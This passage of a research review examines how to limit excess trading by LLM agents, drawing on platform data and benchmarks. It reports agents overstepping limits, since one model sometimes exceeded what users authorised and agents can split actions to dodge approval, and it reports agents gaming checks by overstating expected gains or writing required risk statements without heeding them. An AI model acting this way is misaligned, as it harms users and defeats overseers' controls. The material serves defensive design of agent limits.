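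The evidence for restraint is weaker. In a comparison of prompts, agents urged to show restraint scored 0.52 points higher (interval 0.16 to 0.97) and intervened least. Across the prompts, more intervention was associated with lower scores (correlation −0.72). The researchers call this result provisional because they had retracted earlier findings from similar comparisons.

Requiring agents to write a risk statement did not change the size of their positions. The prompt instructed them to calculate, before opening a position, how far the price could move before the exchange liquidated it. Agents did so for 45% of the positions they opened. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of the positions with a statement and 1.2% of those without one. The statement probably didn't cause the liquidations, because agents decided when to comply, and the researchers think they tended to write it when they were already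 trading aggressively. Since the statement didn't restrain agents, the researchers recommend limiting position size in the software that places orders.

The study's clearest causal evidence is about which markets agents chose, not how often they traded. The software listed the three markets with the largest recent gains, and agents chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was otherwise similar but not listed. Shortening such a list could therefore redirect an agent's trades without reducing them.

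### When settings and written strategy conflict

On DX Terminal Pro, the activity setting still limited trading when a user's written strategy conflicted with it. Agents on the lowest setting traded on 3.95% of calls when their users pressed them to trade in the written strategy, compared with 1.51% otherwise. Even then, they traded less than a quarter as often as agents on the highest setting. On DXAP, written strategies routinely overrode the frequency setting, and agents traded far more often than their users had chosen.

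Barton and colleagues didn't isolate the reason for the difference, but the order of instructions may be part of it. In one early DX Terminal Pro prompt, the general guidance on pace came before the exceptions for high-priority strategies, and 68.6% of decisions to observe still followed the guidance. The researchers fixed this by putting the exceptions first.

An agent can also keep following instructions that its user has deleted. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Developers who let users edit their instructions should therefore clear old ones from the agent's memory.

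Software can catch some conflicting instructions before trading starts. If a user chooses the lowest activity setting but writes "trade aggressively", the software can ask which should apply. A limit that must hold whatever the user writes should be enforced in code. On DX Terminal Pro, a written strategy could influence the size of a trade, but the software rejected any trade above the user's maximum.

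### Do models differ under the same setup?

The two platforms can't show whether the surroundings matter more than the model, because DX Terminal Pro used only one model and a different model ran 86 of the 91 active agents on DXAP in July 2026. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison by varying both the model and the format of the reply. They asked models for a market recommendation on 119 dates, with five options from aggressive buying to aggressive selling.

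| Model | Format of the reply | Share of usable replies that recommended holding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Full, with explanations | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | A probability for each option | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Short, without explanations | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Full, with explanations | 10% |

All the other replies recommended buying gradually. Shortening the reply changed the share of holds far more than changing the model did, which supports Barton and colleagues. Haiku also scored the market numerically, and its scores under the full and short formats had a correlation of 0.96, so its assessment of the market barely changed, while its recommended action often did. But this comparison covers only two models from one company.

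*LiveOption* (2026) tested eight models on trading *options*, contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price, under two sets of instructions. Trading frequency varied more between models than between instructions. The six models with reported frequencies completed between 13.7 and 71.0 trades a month across both sets. Changing the instructions altered one model's trading frequency by a factor of 3.6 but had almost no effect on two others.

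The size of the gap also depends on the measure. In additional tests for *From Knowing to Doing*, the abstention rate was 18% for GPT-5.5 and 3% for Doubao Seed 2.0, but Doubao's turnover was only about 17% higher. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) measured how much agents in a simulated market traded for each dollar of difference between an asset's price and its underlying value, and found that this also varied between model families.

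*When Agents Trade* (2025) tested four agent designs with each of five models and concluded that the design affected returns more than the model did. One design lost 29.15% on Tesla shares with every model, so the choice of model apparently made no difference there. Another lost 38.7% with one model and gained 21.9% with another. These results are only indirect evidence about activity because they measure returns.

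The same study shows how a harness can change what a hold means. The paper describes a hold as keeping the current position, but its prompt and formula for returns treat a hold as having no position. A model that answered "hold" to keep its Tesla shares would in effect have sold them.

Models differ less in how often they trade when they decide only once. In AlphaForgeBench, Zhang and colleagues also had models write trading strategies as code, which ran without further calls to the model. The middle half of each model's strategies made roughly 50 to 250 trades, with similar ranges for all the models. The choice of model therefore seems to matter more when the software leaves more decisions to it. A developer who replaces the model in an agent that decides at every call should measure the agent's activity again.

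### Choosing a limit

The table compares five ways to limit an agent's activity. Published tests support some entries, and the others follow from how each limit works.

| Limit | What it costs | How an agent can comply without acting less | Sign that it is too tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer calls | Slower responses to real changes | Takes larger actions, or sets triggers for extra calls | Important changes come and go between calls |
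| Minimum expected gain | Small but worthwhile actions | Overstates the expected gain | Blocked actions would have paid for themselves on average |
| Action budget | Useful actions after the budget runs out | Makes each action larger, or treats the budget as a quota | Work stops before the agent reaches a decision |
| Waiting period | Mistakes last longer | Switches to a close substitute | Many actions occur as soon as the wait ends |
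| Approval | Reviewers' time, and delay | Splits one large action into several small ones | Reviewers correctly approve almost everything |

A developer can check most of these limits by having the software record each action it blocks and later calculating what that action would have gained after costs. A few profitable blocked trades are weak evidence against a limit, because some bad trades make money by luck. If the blocked actions would have made money on average over many market days, the limit is probably too tight.

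#### Fewer calls

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested the value of timely decisions by replacing each day's portfolio with the one the agent had chosen several days earlier. Longer delays lowered returns. But the delay only postpones the same trades, so the test doesn't measure the effect of deciding less often. The benchmark also leaves out trading costs, which are the main reason to trade less.

Jia and colleagues tested a more selective schedule. Their system computes a market score from numerical data and moves money into cash when the score falls below certain thresholds. A model's output can change the outcome only if the score is near a threshold, so they considered calling the model only on those days. They used the first 60 dates to choose how close the score had to be, then tested that cut-off on the next 59. The schedule called the model on 68% of those 59 dates and kept 98% of the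 changes that daily calls would have made to the portfolio.

Those changes may not have been worth keeping, since a schedule can preserve nearly all of a model's influence even if that influence has no value. Over the whole period, the version with model advice returned 0.9 percentage points less than the version without it, with an interval from −4.7 to +3.6 points.

Schedules also affect crowding when many agents share a market. On DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested ways to reduce such crowding in a simulated market. With each agent on its own schedule, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, but 600 agents still did so in 97%. Splitting orders helped more in a test with 200 agents. They caused a crash in 87 to 93% of runs when each sold in one order, but in none when each split its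 sale into four, even though this meant more orders.

#### A minimum expected gain

This limit comes closest to the definition of excess action, but it depends on a good estimate of the gain. An agent that must state an expected gain can overstate it, and DXAP's risk statement shows that an agent can make a required calculation without using it. A safer approach is for the software to estimate the gain from past trades of the same type, with shrinkage, and compare it with the actual cost.

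A model may not adjust to trading costs on its own. In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) ran one trading agent under a cost model that turned out to be unrealistically harsh, with costs about 122 times as high as in the normal runs. Average turnover fell only from 0.15 to 0.14. This was a single run, so it can't show whether the model disregarded the cost or failed to detect it. On DX Terminal Pro, moving one sentence about an unchanged fee had a much larger effect on the agents' reasoning than the cost increase had on turnover in *CLQT*.

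The threshold is hard to set. *AlphaQuanter* (2025) trained a trading agent with a decision threshold of 1.5%. Raising or lowering it by half a percentage point reduced the annual return by about 40%. A higher threshold led to more holds and smaller falls from the portfolio's peak. A badly chosen one could make the agent give the same answer every time. This sensitivity suggests that a threshold chosen for one period may work poorly in another.

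Jia and colleagues used simpler rules that don't need a forecast of the gain. Their system buys only the ten highest-ranked shares but keeps each share until that share drops out of the top 15. It also skips very small trades. The ranking rule works like a no-trade band, but it delays the sale of shares that are getting worse. Skipping small trades can leave small holdings that no longer serve a purpose.

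#### Budgets and waiting periods

A limit on tool calls can make an agent look restrained when it has failed to submit its decision. Qu and Chen ran six models in a live market for 18 days. In one setup, Gemini 3.5 Flash was recorded as holding on nine of those days. It had worked out which shares to buy, but it used up its tool calls before submitting the new portfolio, so the software recorded a hold. MiniMax-M3 was recorded as holding on eight days because it gave its answers in an invalid format. After the researchers changed how the software handled failed answers, neither model held again in the remaining six days. Software that runs agents should therefore record "no valid answer" separately from "hold".

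A limit on time or rounds can have a similar effect. In an auction described in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents based on one model kept improving their offers one cent at a time until the round ended. They made an average of 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round, while the efficient number was six.

When fees are a percentage of trade value, limiting turnover makes more sense than limiting the number of trades, because an agent could respond to a limit on trades by making each one larger. The developer should enforce any such limit in software, because a number in the prompt can easily become a target, as the minimum shares of observing did on DX Terminal Pro.

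A waiting period prevents an agent from quickly reversing its own trades. The final DX Terminal Pro prompt set a wait of about 40 minutes between selling a token and buying it back, and about 20 minutes between two purchases or two sales of the same token. Specific high-priority orders from the user could override these waits. Since some agents had treated elapsed time as a reason to trade, a wait could encourage them to act as soon as it ended. A waiting period should never stop an agent from closing a dangerous position.

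#### Approval for irreversible steps

Asking a person to approve every action is rarely practical. Reviewing each of the 300,000 actions on DX Terminal Pro for one minute would have taken 5,000 hours, enough to keep about ten people working around the clock for 21 days. The average trade was worth about $67 and incurred about $1.50 in fees. At $30 an hour, a one-minute review would have cost 50 cents, adding a third to the fee. Approval makes more sense for rare actions that could do lasting harm, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

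Removing an ability often takes less work than reviewing its use. DX Terminal Pro's agents could swap tokens but couldn't withdraw money or change their users' settings, so nobody had to review such requests. Instructions alone are less reliable. In the coding tests described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, even when the request stated those limits.

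If approval depends on an action's size, the software should add up related actions, so that an agent can't avoid review by making ten small transfers instead of one large one. A high approval rate can mean either that the requests are safe or that reviewers have stopped reading them. A developer can find out which by adding a few simulated requests that reviewers should reject. If reviewers catch those and approve nearly all the real ones, the developer can safely require approval less often.
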